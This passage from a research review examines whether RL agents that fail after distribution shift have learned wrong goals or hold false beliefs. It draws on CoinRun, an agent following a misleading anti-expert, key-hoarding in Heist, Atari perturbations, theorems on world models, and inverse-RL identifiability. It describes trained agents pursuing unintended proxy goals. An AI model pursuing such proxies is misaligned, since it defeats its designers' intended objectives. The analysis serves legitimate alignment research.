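In their 2021 post, jbkjr and Langosco describe the procedure differently, saying they tested all the agents on levels with randomly placed coins and recorded both outcomes there. If so, the mix of levels would not explain the rise, and the two rates would have the same denominator. But the rates would still not be independent, because an agent that dies early has no chance to run past the coin. An increase in deaths would therefore reduce the number of goal failures even if the agents' goals hadn't improved.

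On either account, a death is weak evidence of what the agent was pursuing. An agent that falls into a chasm on its way to the coin is counted the same way as one that falls in while just running to the right. It is still unknown whether agents kept the intended goal in the episodes labelled as capability failures.

### When the picture changes

In slides for a talk on the same work, Langosco and colleagues give a different example of capability failure in CoinRun. They changed the contrast of the image the agent receives. The coin, the saws and the effects of each button stayed the same, so this is a failure of perception. They give no failure rates or test of the agent's goal for this example, and it is best read as an illustration of the broad sense.

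The ordinary CoinRun agent would be a poor subject for such a test. It pursues the right-hand end of the level even at normal contrast, so it doesn't have the intended goal to begin with. An agent trained with coins in varied positions would be a better candidate. Experimenters could first confirm that it goes to the coin wherever the coin is placed, then alter the picture or the strength of its jump and see whether its failed attempts are still directed towards the coin.

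Shah and colleagues' flipped-view example has a similar gap. The agent that got stuck near the top of the map has to visit coloured spheres in the correct order in a simulated 3D landscape full of obstacles. Shah and colleagues write that with its view upside down it "doesn't seem to do anything coherent", and they use the example only to show what goal misgeneralization is not.

But the agent might have been pushing towards a sphere that looked further up but was actually further down. Moving the spheres and checking whether the agent gets stuck somewhere else would help settle this. Shah and colleagues show one path and report no failure rate, so it remains unclear whether the agent kept its goal.

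### When the partner misleads

The same agent lost much more reward when it failed in another test. The correct order of the spheres is random in each episode, and the agent doesn't know it at the start. It gets a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. In training, it was often joined by a bot that visited the spheres in the correct order and disappeared at a random point. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot had gone.

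For the test, Shah and colleagues replaced this bot with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the worst possible order and never disappeared. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. It did far worse than a random policy, while an agent that stood still would usually have earned 0 or 1. The agent received its past reward as an input, so it had the information needed to detect the problem.

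Shah and colleagues conclude that the agent's goal was to follow its partner. Training had never rewarded following itself, although it included an extra exercise in predicting the partner's position. The agent could clearly still navigate and imitate, but the experiment doesn't directly show that it had lost the intended goal. An agent that still aimed to visit the spheres in the right order, and had learned that partners know the order, would also follow the anti-expert to the first wrong sphere. The agent's persistence after repeated penalties counts against this explanation, though less so if training had never taught it that a penalty means the partner is wrong. The agent's developers proposed training it with a wider range of partners. That might well solve the problem, but it could do so by correcting either the agent's goal or its belief that partners know the order.

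Another experiment by Shah and colleagues leaves a similar doubt. In a small grid world, an agent earns reward for eating apples and loses reward when monsters catch it, and it can collect shields that destroy the monsters. Shah and colleagues trained agents on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around, and tested them on 200-step episodes. After the first 25 steps the agents had often destroyed every monster, but they kept collecting shields and so ate fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes switched to apples. Shah and colleagues describe the failure as a misgeneralized goal of collecting shields. It could also be a habit left over from when shields were a means to an end, and the number of shields collected would be the same either way.

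### Changing the rules and leaving the reward alone

A direct test of what happens when an agent's means stop working would change the environment's dynamics and keep the task the same. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it *dynamics generalisation* when only the dynamics differ between training and testing, and *task generalisation* when only the reward function differs. Neither term describes the goal the agent has learned. An experimenter can keep the reward function fixed and still find that the agent was pursuing something else all along.

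The cleanest recent experiment with changed rules uses Atari games, which are not procedurally generated. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered the games by overwriting values in their memory while they ran. Most of the changes should make a game easier. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a motorway, and the altered version stops all the cars. Choosing such changes addresses an objection to many generalization tests, that the agent may have failed because the new task was harder.

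To check that the changes made the games easier, researchers had about 130 people each practise one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes and then play both the original and the altered version. People scored clearly higher on the altered version of 13 games, slightly lower on one, and noticeably lower on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had a new layout. Agents trained for 200 million frames handled the changes much worse. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half of its score above random play on 10 of the 15 games. Its average score across the wider set of variations was still above the human level because it had started so far above it.

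Pong provides the best candidate for a false means-end belief. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's position is a reliable guide to the ball's. Earlier research, which Blüml and colleagues build on, found that agents learned to use that guide. In the altered version, the opponent stays still while the ball is travelling towards the agent. The ball, the agent's paddle and the scoring work as before, but the agents' scores drop. This would make sense if the agents were still trying to return the ball but had misjudged where it was.

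Blüml and colleagues did not test whether agents failed because of bad means or bad goals. They treat a falling score on an easier game as evidence of a "misaligned" policy, meaning one that picks the right actions for the wrong reasons, which covers both failures. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother who has to rescue her child and can also score by punching monkeys, and the researchers note that agents put fighting before the rescue. Removing the monkeys takes away something the agents may have been pursuing for its own sake. An average over Pong and Kangaroo therefore mixes the two failures, though this kind of experiment could have separated them.

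Some of the study's agents received a list of objects with their positions and sizes instead of raw pixels. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in performance. Trouble with reading the picture therefore can't be the main cause of those drops. Agents that used decision trees did best in this group, with losses below 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

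Researchers can also measure an agent's means directly, without giving it a task. *Before We Adapt* (2026) trained two kinds of world model in one part of FourRooms, a small world of four connected rooms, and measured how well they predicted the effect of a single action in the other rooms without further training. The result depended strongly on whether the models were given the agent's position and direction, the distances to nearby obstacles, or both. A step forward works the same way in every room, but the coordinates differ, and the paper suggests that this alone may account for part of the error. A model's predictions about its actions can therefore become wrong even when the local rules have not changed. Because the test involves no goal, it can reveal a fault in the world model but not whether an agent with that fault would still pursue the right goal.

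The evidence that the goal survives is stronger in agents that plan, because some of them have explicit targets that an observer can read. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes "delusional" behaviour, in which an agent acts, often erratically, in pursuit of a target it can't reach. An observer who saw only the movements might conclude that the agent had no aim, but the target shows what it was pursuing.

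Zhao and colleagues added a check for unreachable targets, which only gave the agent better information about which targets were feasible. They left the original agent and the component that proposes its targets unchanged. Delusional behaviour fell and performance improved in several kinds of planning agent. If correcting a belief is enough to make an agent succeed at its original task, its goal was probably sound. However, the false beliefs in these experiments came from targets the agents themselves invented, not from a change in the world's rules after training.

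## Can a wrong belief be told apart from a wrong goal?

With most agents, an observer sees only behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from the right goal with false beliefs or from a wrong goal with true ones. A courier who drives to a closed bridge every morning may want to deliver the parcel and believe the bridge is open, or may know it is closed and like standing at the barrier. If nothing else in the town changes, an observer could watch the courier for a year without learning which explanation is right.

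### Why behaviour alone leaves the answer open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people want by watching what they do, but the argument applies to any agent with a policy. They split an agent into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything between wanting and doing, including false beliefs and bad reasoning. A pair (*p*, *R*) explains a policy π if

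p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function, because a planner can output π whatever reward function it receives. So even a complete record of what an agent would do in every state doesn't rule out any goal.

Most of these planners are absurd, but preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule them all out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and goal, and find that some absurd explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. In one, the agent wants nothing and just has the policy built in. In another, it wants at each moment exactly the action it is taking. A sensible explanation is longer because it also has to specify which mistakes the agent makes and how large they are. Simplicity can't even settle whether the agent wants an outcome or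 its opposite. If wanting parcels delivered explains the courier's behaviour, so does wanting them undelivered, combined with a planner that always works against its own goal, and the second explanation is hardly any longer.

The claim that sensible explanations are longer is partly a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to the number and variety of human biases, but the sensible explanation for a small artificial agent with one outdated belief might be fairly short. An explanation that reverses the agent's goal would still be about as short.

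Watching the agent in more environments doesn't solve the problem either. If observers could assume that an agent always acts optimally, they could identify its reward function, up to harmless rescaling, by watching it under every possible set of dynamics. Without that assumption, more environments only give them more behaviour to explain. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which can't come from observation alone. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

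*Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves a related limit for an observer who knows much more. This observer has the agent's world model and decision procedure, and wants to know how much of the agent's lost reward is due to each. The paper constructs a family of two-step worlds in which the total loss is the same, but the decision procedure's share ranges from none of it to all of it. The agent behaves identically in all of these worlds, however many episodes the observer watches. The worlds differ only in what would happen if the agent took actions it never tries.

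### How the agents-and-devices test picks a goal

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization relies on a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The method avoids the impasse through a normative assumption, which in the paper's experiments is that an agent knows its environment and usually takes the best action for its goal.

The calculation starts with a list of candidate goals, such as every square in a maze, and finds the best moves toward each goal from every position. To get the probability of the observed path if an agent produced it, the calculation assumes that the agent takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move otherwise, then averages over all values of ε and all goals. A *device* reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. With even prior odds between agent and device, Bayes' rule gives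 the probability that the path came from an agent.

Langosco and colleagues applied this to four kinds of path in a 20-by-20 grid. They scripted the paths to imitate different ways of generalizing, so no trained agent was involved. In the two middle columns, a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Agent explanation, −log *p* | Device explanation, −log *p* | Probability of being an agent |
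|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position; walks straight to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved; walks to its old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| New starting point; moves at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved; walks to its new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row is their example of a goal failure, and the third is their example of a capability failure. The test easily tells these two apart, but the third path is a random walk, which is a capability failure only in the broad sense. None of the four paths comes from an agent that is trying to reach the right place but has a false map.

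The test as Orseau and colleagues ran it can't represent such an agent, because its agent explanations differ only in the goal. Suppose the courier takes ten steps towards the closed bridge, and the only open route to the customer lies in the opposite direction. Suppose also that only one of four possible moves is best at each step. If the courier's goal is the square beside the barrier, all ten steps are best moves, and the test's formula gives the path a probability of 1/11. If the goal is the customer's door, all ten steps are mistakes, and the probability is 3¹⁰ times smaller, so the test would favour the barrier over the door by 59,049 to 1. It would correctly classify the courier as an agent but get the goal wrong.

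A third explanation is that the courier wants to reach the door and believes the bridge is open. Given that belief, all ten steps are again best moves, so the probability is 1/11, the same as for a courier who likes barriers. The choice between these two explanations depends only on how plausible each seemed beforehand.

Orseau and colleagues' general framework allows an agent to learn and to have an imperfect model of its environment, but in their experiments they calculate the best moves from the true maze. Extending the calculation to false maps would take much more computation, since every goal would have to be combined with every map. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) observes that inverse reinforcement learning generally takes information about the environment as given. It says that no known method infers an agent's whole mental state from its policy, and that such a method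 would probably be computationally infeasible.

The existing method tolerates inefficient behavior. One path in Orseau and colleagues' experiments took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the method still classified whatever produced it as an agent with near certainty. The method assumes that an agent sometimes moves at random, which accounts for scattered errors. But a false belief produces the same error every time, and the method treats that as evidence of a different goal.

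### What extra information can add

Armstrong and Mindermann's result also came up in the discussion of *2-D Robustness*. One reader asked why capabilities and alignment should have separate axes if a policy can't be divided into a planner and a goal. Another replied that the result only rules out dividing a policy without additional assumptions, and that "we have additional information all the time". People can often tell incompetence from bad intent, and researchers can experiment with prompts or further training.

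This answer works well in practice. The designers of an artificial agent know what they rewarded and which situations it met in training, and they can put identical copies of it into any new situation. They still need assumptions to interpret the results, but these can be modest, such as that the agent doesn't systematically work against its own goal.

Shah and colleagues propose that a model has a capability if light tuning quickly brings it out. They define the goals consistent with a model's behaviour as the capabilities it shows without any tuning. This definition doesn't require finding anything resembling a desire inside the model.

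But successful tuning doesn't show what it changed. If the firm pays the courier a bonus for each delivery by road, deliveries may resume because the courier has learned that the bridge is closed, or because the courier now likes the road. Under the criterion, a model also counts as capable when it lacks one crucial fact it could learn quickly, like the courier at the barrier.

Failed tuning can also mislead, because the method of tuning or testing may be at fault. For example, Keshari's Miner agents seemed to have lost their skill only because of how the experimenter selected their actions.

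A more informative test would supply facts without rewarding anything. If the courier delivers the parcels once it has a new map, it probably wanted to deliver them all along, because a map contains no instruction about where to go. This test is easy to run on language models because a prompt can supply a fact, though it may also contain hints about what the user wants. Further training on rewards can't separate a wrong belief from a wrong goal as cleanly.

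### Keys and chests

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that the question can be hard even in a simple game. They adapted the Procgen game Heist into a maze containing keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by touching it and uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and in the test there were twice as many keys as chests.

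In the test, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent learned this goal partly because it encountered keys more often than it received rewards.

But the agent may also have wanted to open chests and believed that it would need every key. This belief was true in training, where there was always another chest to open. The delay would hardly have mattered to such an agent, because training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step. Opening a chest 100 steps later reduced its value by only about 10%.

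One observation favours the first explanation. The game shows pictures of the keys the agent is carrying in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them while there were still chests to open. This is odd for an agent that wants open chests and already has keys. The observation isn't conclusive, because an agent that mistook the pictures for more keys, and thought it needed them all, might do the same.

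The agent that cut down trees too fast in Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld is similarly ambiguous, since it may have valued fast chopping or misjudged how quickly trees grow back.

### Two tests from animal learning

Psychologists have faced the same problem with rats that press levers. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* credits Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine with the view that goal-directed action combines knowledge of what an action causes with the value of the outcome. Experimenters can change either one without changing the other.

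*Outcome devaluation* tests the goal. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version in which a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and to pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenters then give it one of the foods until it is full. Next, it chooses between the lever and the chain, usually without receiving any food, so that it can't learn from the results. If it avoids the action that used to produce the food it is tired of, its behaviour depends on how much it currently values the outcome. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* reports the same effect in an experiment with 14 people, who chose the option linked to the devalued outcome less often at the start of the test.

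*Contingency degradation* tests the means-end belief. The food stays as attractive, but the experimenters also deliver it when the rat does nothing, so pressing the lever no longer makes food more likely. A rat that keeps track of what its actions cause will press less. In *Controlling one's world*, marmosets learned two actions that each earned a different juice. The researchers then gave the animals one of the juices for free, and counted an animal as goal-directed if it responded less when the free juice was the one its action would have earned. Because the tests change different things, researchers can run both on the same animals, as in *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*.

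Similar tests could help explain why the agent collects keys. The table adds a third possibility, that it does so out of habit, without any goal.

| Change to the game | Wants open chests, believes it will need every key | Wants keys | Has a habit of collecting keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chests lose their value | Stops collecting keys | Keeps collecting | Keeps collecting |
| Chests open without keys, and the agent has learned this | Goes straight to the chests | Keeps collecting | Keeps collecting |
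| An unfamiliar obstacle blocks the usual way to a key | Looks for another way | Looks for another way | Repeats the usual moves |

The first two changes would distinguish a wrong belief from a wrong goal, but what looks like a wrong goal could still be a habit. Psychologists usually interpret an animal's insensitivity to devaluation as habit. The third change helps tell a wrong goal from a habit, provided the agent is skilled enough to find another way to reach its goal.

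These tests are harder to run on a network than on a rat. The agent can't get full of chests as a rat gets full of food, and this one had no memory and saw only the current image, so it couldn't learn during an episode that chests no longer earned a reward. The experimenters would have to train it further, for example in mazes where it starts with keys, finds no others, and gets no reward for opening chests. Then they could freeze the network, put keys back in the maze, and see whether it still collected them. If it stopped, that would be good evidence that it had been collecting keys in order to open chests, as long as the extra training hadn't damaged its behaviour in general.

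Removing all the chests would be easier but less informative. The agent never saw a maze without chests in training, so it might keep collecting keys only because it had learned nothing else to do. Langosco and colleagues report none of these tests.

### When a means becomes an end

An agent may at first treat keys as a means and later treat them as a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies one way this can happen, when an agent learns its reward function from human choices. In the paper's example, an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and believe they are good for her health. If she enjoys them, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

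They call the mistake *conflation* of reward and value. The reward *r*(*s*) is what a state is worth in itself, and the value *V*\*(*s*) measures the future reward that an optimal agent can expect from there. A learned reward function *r̂* conflates them if, apart from shifting and rescaling, it equals

(1 − β) r + β V\*

for some β above 0 and at most 1. Here β is the degree of conflation, so at β = 1 the agent treats value as though it were reward.

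Marklund and colleagues use a world of three states to show that even a small β can be disastrous. A "common" state is worth 0, an intermediate state is worth −1 per step, and a final state is worth a large amount *M*, after which the agent returns to the common state. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε. The best policy keeps moving through the intermediate state to the final one.

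Suppose *M* is 100 and ε is 1%. The best policy under the true reward function then earns about 0.97 points per step on average. Suppose also that the learned reward function is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 points instead of −1. An agent that stays in that state forever earns 5 points per step under the learned reward function, while the truly best policy earns about 1.03. The agent loses 1 point per step under the true reward function, which is the worst average possible in this world.

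The standard way of learning rewards from choices can cause this. It assumes that people compare two short clips only by the rewards within them, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this and each clip shows a single step, then with enough comparisons the learned reward function equals the value function apart from a constant. In practice, reward and value would be mixed less neatly, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings.

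In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In one experiment, the trained agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The learned reward function gave it points for being on the top rung, but its behavior looks like that of an agent that wants the key and can't find the way.

The reward in Keys and Chests was correct, unlike the learned reward function in Montezuma's Revenge, but a similar mixture could arise inside an agent trained on the correct reward. The value of holding a key depends on what an open chest is worth and on the chance that the key will open one. If a network has learned only the combined value, "it wants keys" and "it expects keys to lead to open chests" may be two descriptions of the same number. The devaluation test would still show whether that number falls when chests become worthless.

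### Inferring beliefs and goals separately

Some methods try to infer both beliefs and goals from behaviour. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider a person comparing two clips of a robot heading for treasure. In one clip the robot takes one step towards the left edge of a grid, and in the other it takes two steps. The person prefers the first clip because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure. A learning system that assumed the person understood the grid would infer that they liked the left edge.

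Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip by

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

where *V* is the future reward that the person expects after the clip ends, whether or not they are right. Rewards count at every step but *V* counts only once, at the end, so comparisons between many different clips can separate them. The false belief about the edge ends up in *V*, and *r* still describes what the person wants. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works if the person's choices are consistent with a single picture of how the future unfolds, among other conditions. In simulations, the method recovered the reward function from choices based on false beliefs.

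Van Roy (2025) mentions a further complication in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*: people may track different features of a situation from those in the learning system's description of it. The method also needs someone who can compare clips, which a game-playing agent normally can't do.

Another approach is to start by treating one of the unknowns as known. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) first observes people on tasks where it assumes their goals are known, and infers how they think their actions affect the world. It then uses these beliefs to infer what they want in new tasks. For a trained agent, the first step assumes part of what researchers want to find out. They know which reward they used in training, but not whether the agent adopted it as its goal.

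*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) assumes that an agent acts rationally given its own model of the world, and looks for the model that best explains its behaviour. In a simulated foraging task, the inferred model closely matched the agent's actual model. The method could also detect superstitions, such as a belief that two independent food sources are connected, but only if the researchers include that belief among the possible models.

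Varying the environment can also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that a reward function that transfers to new environments can be learned by observing behaviour in sufficiently different ones, even if the true reward remains partly uncertain. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the demonstrator to be slightly wrong about the objective, and finds that the learned reward transfers about as well as the demonstrator does. But the demonstrator must still act on the true dynamics of each environment, so the result doesn't cover a courier with an outdated map.

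*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions the agent might take after a shift, without choosing among the several world models that will fit the same behaviour. This may be enough for a safety decision if all the actions that remain possible are acceptable.

Other research trains neural networks to attribute mental states to other agents. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) used a design borrowed from psychology, in which objects sometimes swapped places while an agent was pursuing one of them. The agent could change course if it saw the swap, but carried on as before if the swap happened out of sight, which is a sign of a false belief. The design is useful because the agent's preferences are the same in both cases and only its information differs.

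Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a network with separate outputs for beliefs and preferences. Its input was the walks of simulated pedestrians to 24 destinations, such as places to get food or attend a class. All the destinations were open, but a pedestrian could wrongly believe that up to five were closed. The training data contained 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians, labelled with the pedestrians' actual beliefs and preferences. After training, the network had to infer both from the walks alone.

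The network inferred pedestrians' preferences fairly well but was much worse at inferring their false beliefs. Its beliefs output was right for 76.1% of destinations, but at least 19 of the 24 were always believed open, so answering "open" every time would have been right at least 79% of the time. The F1 score for destinations believed closed is more informative, because it combines how many of them the network found with how often it was right when it reported one. The network scored 33.3%, while always answering "open" would score 0. Removing the beliefs output hardly affected the network's predictions of where pedestrians were going, but removing the desires output made them much worse.

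The beliefs output did influence those predictions in the expected direction. When Doering and colleagues edited it to mark a pedestrian's destination as closed, the network predicted a lower probability for that destination.

The network relied mainly on changes in habit to identify false beliefs. If a pedestrian used to visit a café and has recently stopped, they may think it has closed. They may also have stopped liking coffee, but the simulation excluded this by giving every pedestrian fixed preferences. Doering and colleagues do not claim that beliefs and desires can be identified from behaviour alone. If an agent's goal might have changed, it would need a different test, such as telling it that the café is open and seeing whether it goes back.

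### Looking inside the agent

Researchers can also look for goals and beliefs in the agent's network. Langosco and colleagues examined their CoinRun agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward. Its estimate peaked at the end wall whether or not a coin was there. They also calculated how strongly each pixel influenced the estimate. The wall mattered at least as much as the coin, but they couldn't rule out that the coin mattered somewhat. They often couldn't tell whether a feature raised or lowered the estimate; saws, for instance, sometimes seemed to raise it.

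Langosco and colleagues interpret the critic as having learned the wrong goal. But a critic predicts reward, and this one predicted a reward at the wall that never came, so it could equally be described as holding a false belief about where rewards are found. The prediction also doesn't explain why the agent ran past the coin, because in PPO the critic helps train the policy but plays no part in choosing actions after training. To show that a belief or goal found inside a network causes a failure, researchers would have to change it and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

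## Must a competent agent have learned how its actions bring about its goals?

A courier can deliver every parcel by knowing where each road leads, or just by following a fixed habit for each address. If competence always required knowing how actions bring about goals, researchers could assume that every competent agent has means-end beliefs, and look for those that have become false. A recent theorem proves that competence does require this knowledge in agents that can pursue a wide enough range of goals. But some trained models perform very well on a single kind of task while having learned surprisingly little about the world in which the task takes place.

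### The theorem

The agent in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) receives a goal as an instruction, and its policy chooses each action based on that goal and everything that has happened so far. The simplest goals are to reach some state on the next move, or to reach it eventually. Longer goals combine several simple goals in sequence, and a goal's *depth* is the number of simple goals in the sequence. "Collect the parcel, cross the bridge, then ring the bell" has a depth of 3. A goal can also include alternatives, such as delivering the parcel or leaving it with a neighbour.

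The theorem measures competence by a failure rate, δ, which is a form of regret. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 10% achieves it at least 72% of the time. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to some depth n.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who has the agent's policy can calculate an estimate, P̂, such that

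|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an action that works half the time, the largest possible errors are as follows.

| Depth of goals | Failure rate of 10% | Failure rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24 percentage points | 71 percentage points |
| 101 | 7 percentage points | 22 percentage points |
| 1,001 | 2 percentage points | 7 percentage points |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must therefore have learned the probabilities fairly accurately, if it keeps up that rate on very deep goals. At a depth of 1, the formula gives no limit. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only ever has to reach a state on its next move needs no such model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

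### Reading the model from the agent's choices

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose the bridge opens and closes at random and is open on 70% of attempts. The courier must first turn left or right, then attempt the crossing 10 times. If it turns left, it achieves the goal by getting across at most r times; if it turns right, by getting across more than r times.

A competent courier turns right if r is 6, because the right turn wins 65% of the time, and left if r is 7, because the right turn then wins only 38% of the time. The switch between 6 and 7 shows that the policy reflects a probability of about 70%, and more attempts would give a more precise figure. A courier with a failure rate of 30% would have to switch at the same point, because the worse turn is too unlikely to win compared with the better one. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its first move can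 estimate this probability without looking inside its network.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities never change, and that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out a town where the van can crash beyond repair. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random.

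*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a failure rate below 50%, because an agent that decided every bet by coin toss would meet a 50% standard while revealing nothing. For agents that see only part of the state, the proof oddly requires goals that still refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

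Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough. For example, a courier could bet either that it will cross the bridge several times in a row or that it will find the bridge closed on the next attempt. If an optimal courier prefers betting on three crossings to betting on one closure, but prefers betting on one closure to betting on four crossings, the bridge must be open between 68% and 72% of the time.

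Real agents rarely meet a standard on every goal. Richens and colleagues therefore tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and more accurate for agents that could handle deeper goals.

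The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan, as an agent with an explicit transition model does.

### Why the guarantee does not survive a shift

In the formula, P describes the environment in which the agent is competent. If the bridge was open 99% of the time in training, a competent courier's policy reflects a figure close to 99%. The theorem gives no reason to expect that figure to change when the bridge closes.

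The theorem implies that a large enough shift must cause failures. The estimate depends only on the policy, so it stays the same if the policy does. Suppose the courier has a failure rate of 10% on goals up to a depth of 101. The estimate must then be within 1.5 percentage points of the old figure, 99%. To be equally competent after the shift, the courier would need an estimate within 4.5 points of the new figure, 10%. A courier who gets no news of the change will therefore exceed its earlier failure rate on some goals in the altered town. An agent that learns from experience may recover later, but some of its first choices will be wrong.

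The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If the bridge is closed only 1% of the time, an error of 1.5 percentage points allows an estimate of zero. A courier can therefore be highly competent without having learned that the bridge ever closes, and a shift may make closures common.

Richens and colleagues describe a variant of the theorem that applies to agents with outdated beliefs. If an agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, researchers can recover that model from the same bets, whether or not the model is true. After the bridge closes, the courier would still bet as though it were open 99% of the time, and researchers could infer its false belief from those bets. But they would have to assume that the courier was still trying to win, so the method can't show by itself that the goal is intact.

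### What robustness to many shifts requires

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves an earlier theorem that deals with shifts directly. If an agent performs well after many different changes to its environment, without any practice in the changed conditions, it must have learned an approximate *causal model*, which records which features of the world influence which others, and how strongly.

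Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to find out what has changed. To judge the patients' risks well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects various diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

The proof again works by finding the points where the agent's decision switches, this time as the mix of changes to the environment varies. For almost all environments that meet the assumptions, an agent with no regret yields an exact causal model. If the agent has a little regret, the model has errors proportional to the regret and may omit weak causal links.

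This requires more knowledge than pursuing many goals in a fixed environment. The courier can plan deliveries by predicting how often rain and heavy traffic will occur together, without knowing whether the rain causes the traffic. But if the council bans cars for a day, the courier needs to know the direction of cause and effect to work out that the ban won't stop the rain.

The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must cope with every change of a certain simple type, to any feature of the environment, and with every mixture of such changes. Its decision also can't affect the features that determine how good the outcome is. Making a diagnosis meets this second condition, but driving a van does not. Richens and Everitt expect that the second condition can be dropped, and Friedl and colleagues credit Ceriscioli and Mohan with a partial extension in 2025.

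The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred. A perfect causal model lets the courier work out what to do if the bridge closes, but the courier still has to find out that the bridge has closed. Richens and Everitt point out that coping with unannounced changes is harder, so it requires at least as much causal knowledge.

Friedl and colleagues restate the result in terms of the agent's beliefs. As an agent approaches optimal performance under every shift, its own model of the environment approaches the true one. Their example of an agent with a false model is a football referee who thinks the linesmen have taken bribes. The linesmen are always right, but the referee ignores them and disallows a good goal. The referee wants to make the correct call and has all the necessary information, so the mistake comes from the false model. If the referee had learned this mistrust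 in a league where bribery was common, the mistake would be capability misgeneralization in the narrow sense.

They also note that the theorem takes the agent's goal as given. If an agent robustly succeeds at a known goal, we can therefore infer that it has a correct model. We can't infer from a failure that its model was wrong, because the agent may have had a correct model and a different goal.

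### Good directions from a poor map

How much can an agent achieve without a good model? In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on turn-by-turn directions for Manhattan taxi rides. Given an origin and a destination, each network learned to predict the next turn. A network trained on shortest routes gave valid directions for about 99% of new journeys, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

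The researchers then tested whether the network consistently tracked where each route led. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the same turns should be possible from there on. A true map would score 1 on this test, and the network scored 0.10. A second network, trained on random walks through the city, scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the second network's routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Adding random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's errors, produced a map much closer to the real one.

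In the most practical test, the researchers randomly replaced some of the network's turns with detours, which were other legal turns from which it could still reach the destination. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. The training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance per turn puts a detour in roughly a third of journeys. Nearly that many failed, which suggests that a single detour usually ruined the route. The random-walk network was trained on far more varied journeys, and 97% of its routes were still valid when half of all turns were detours.

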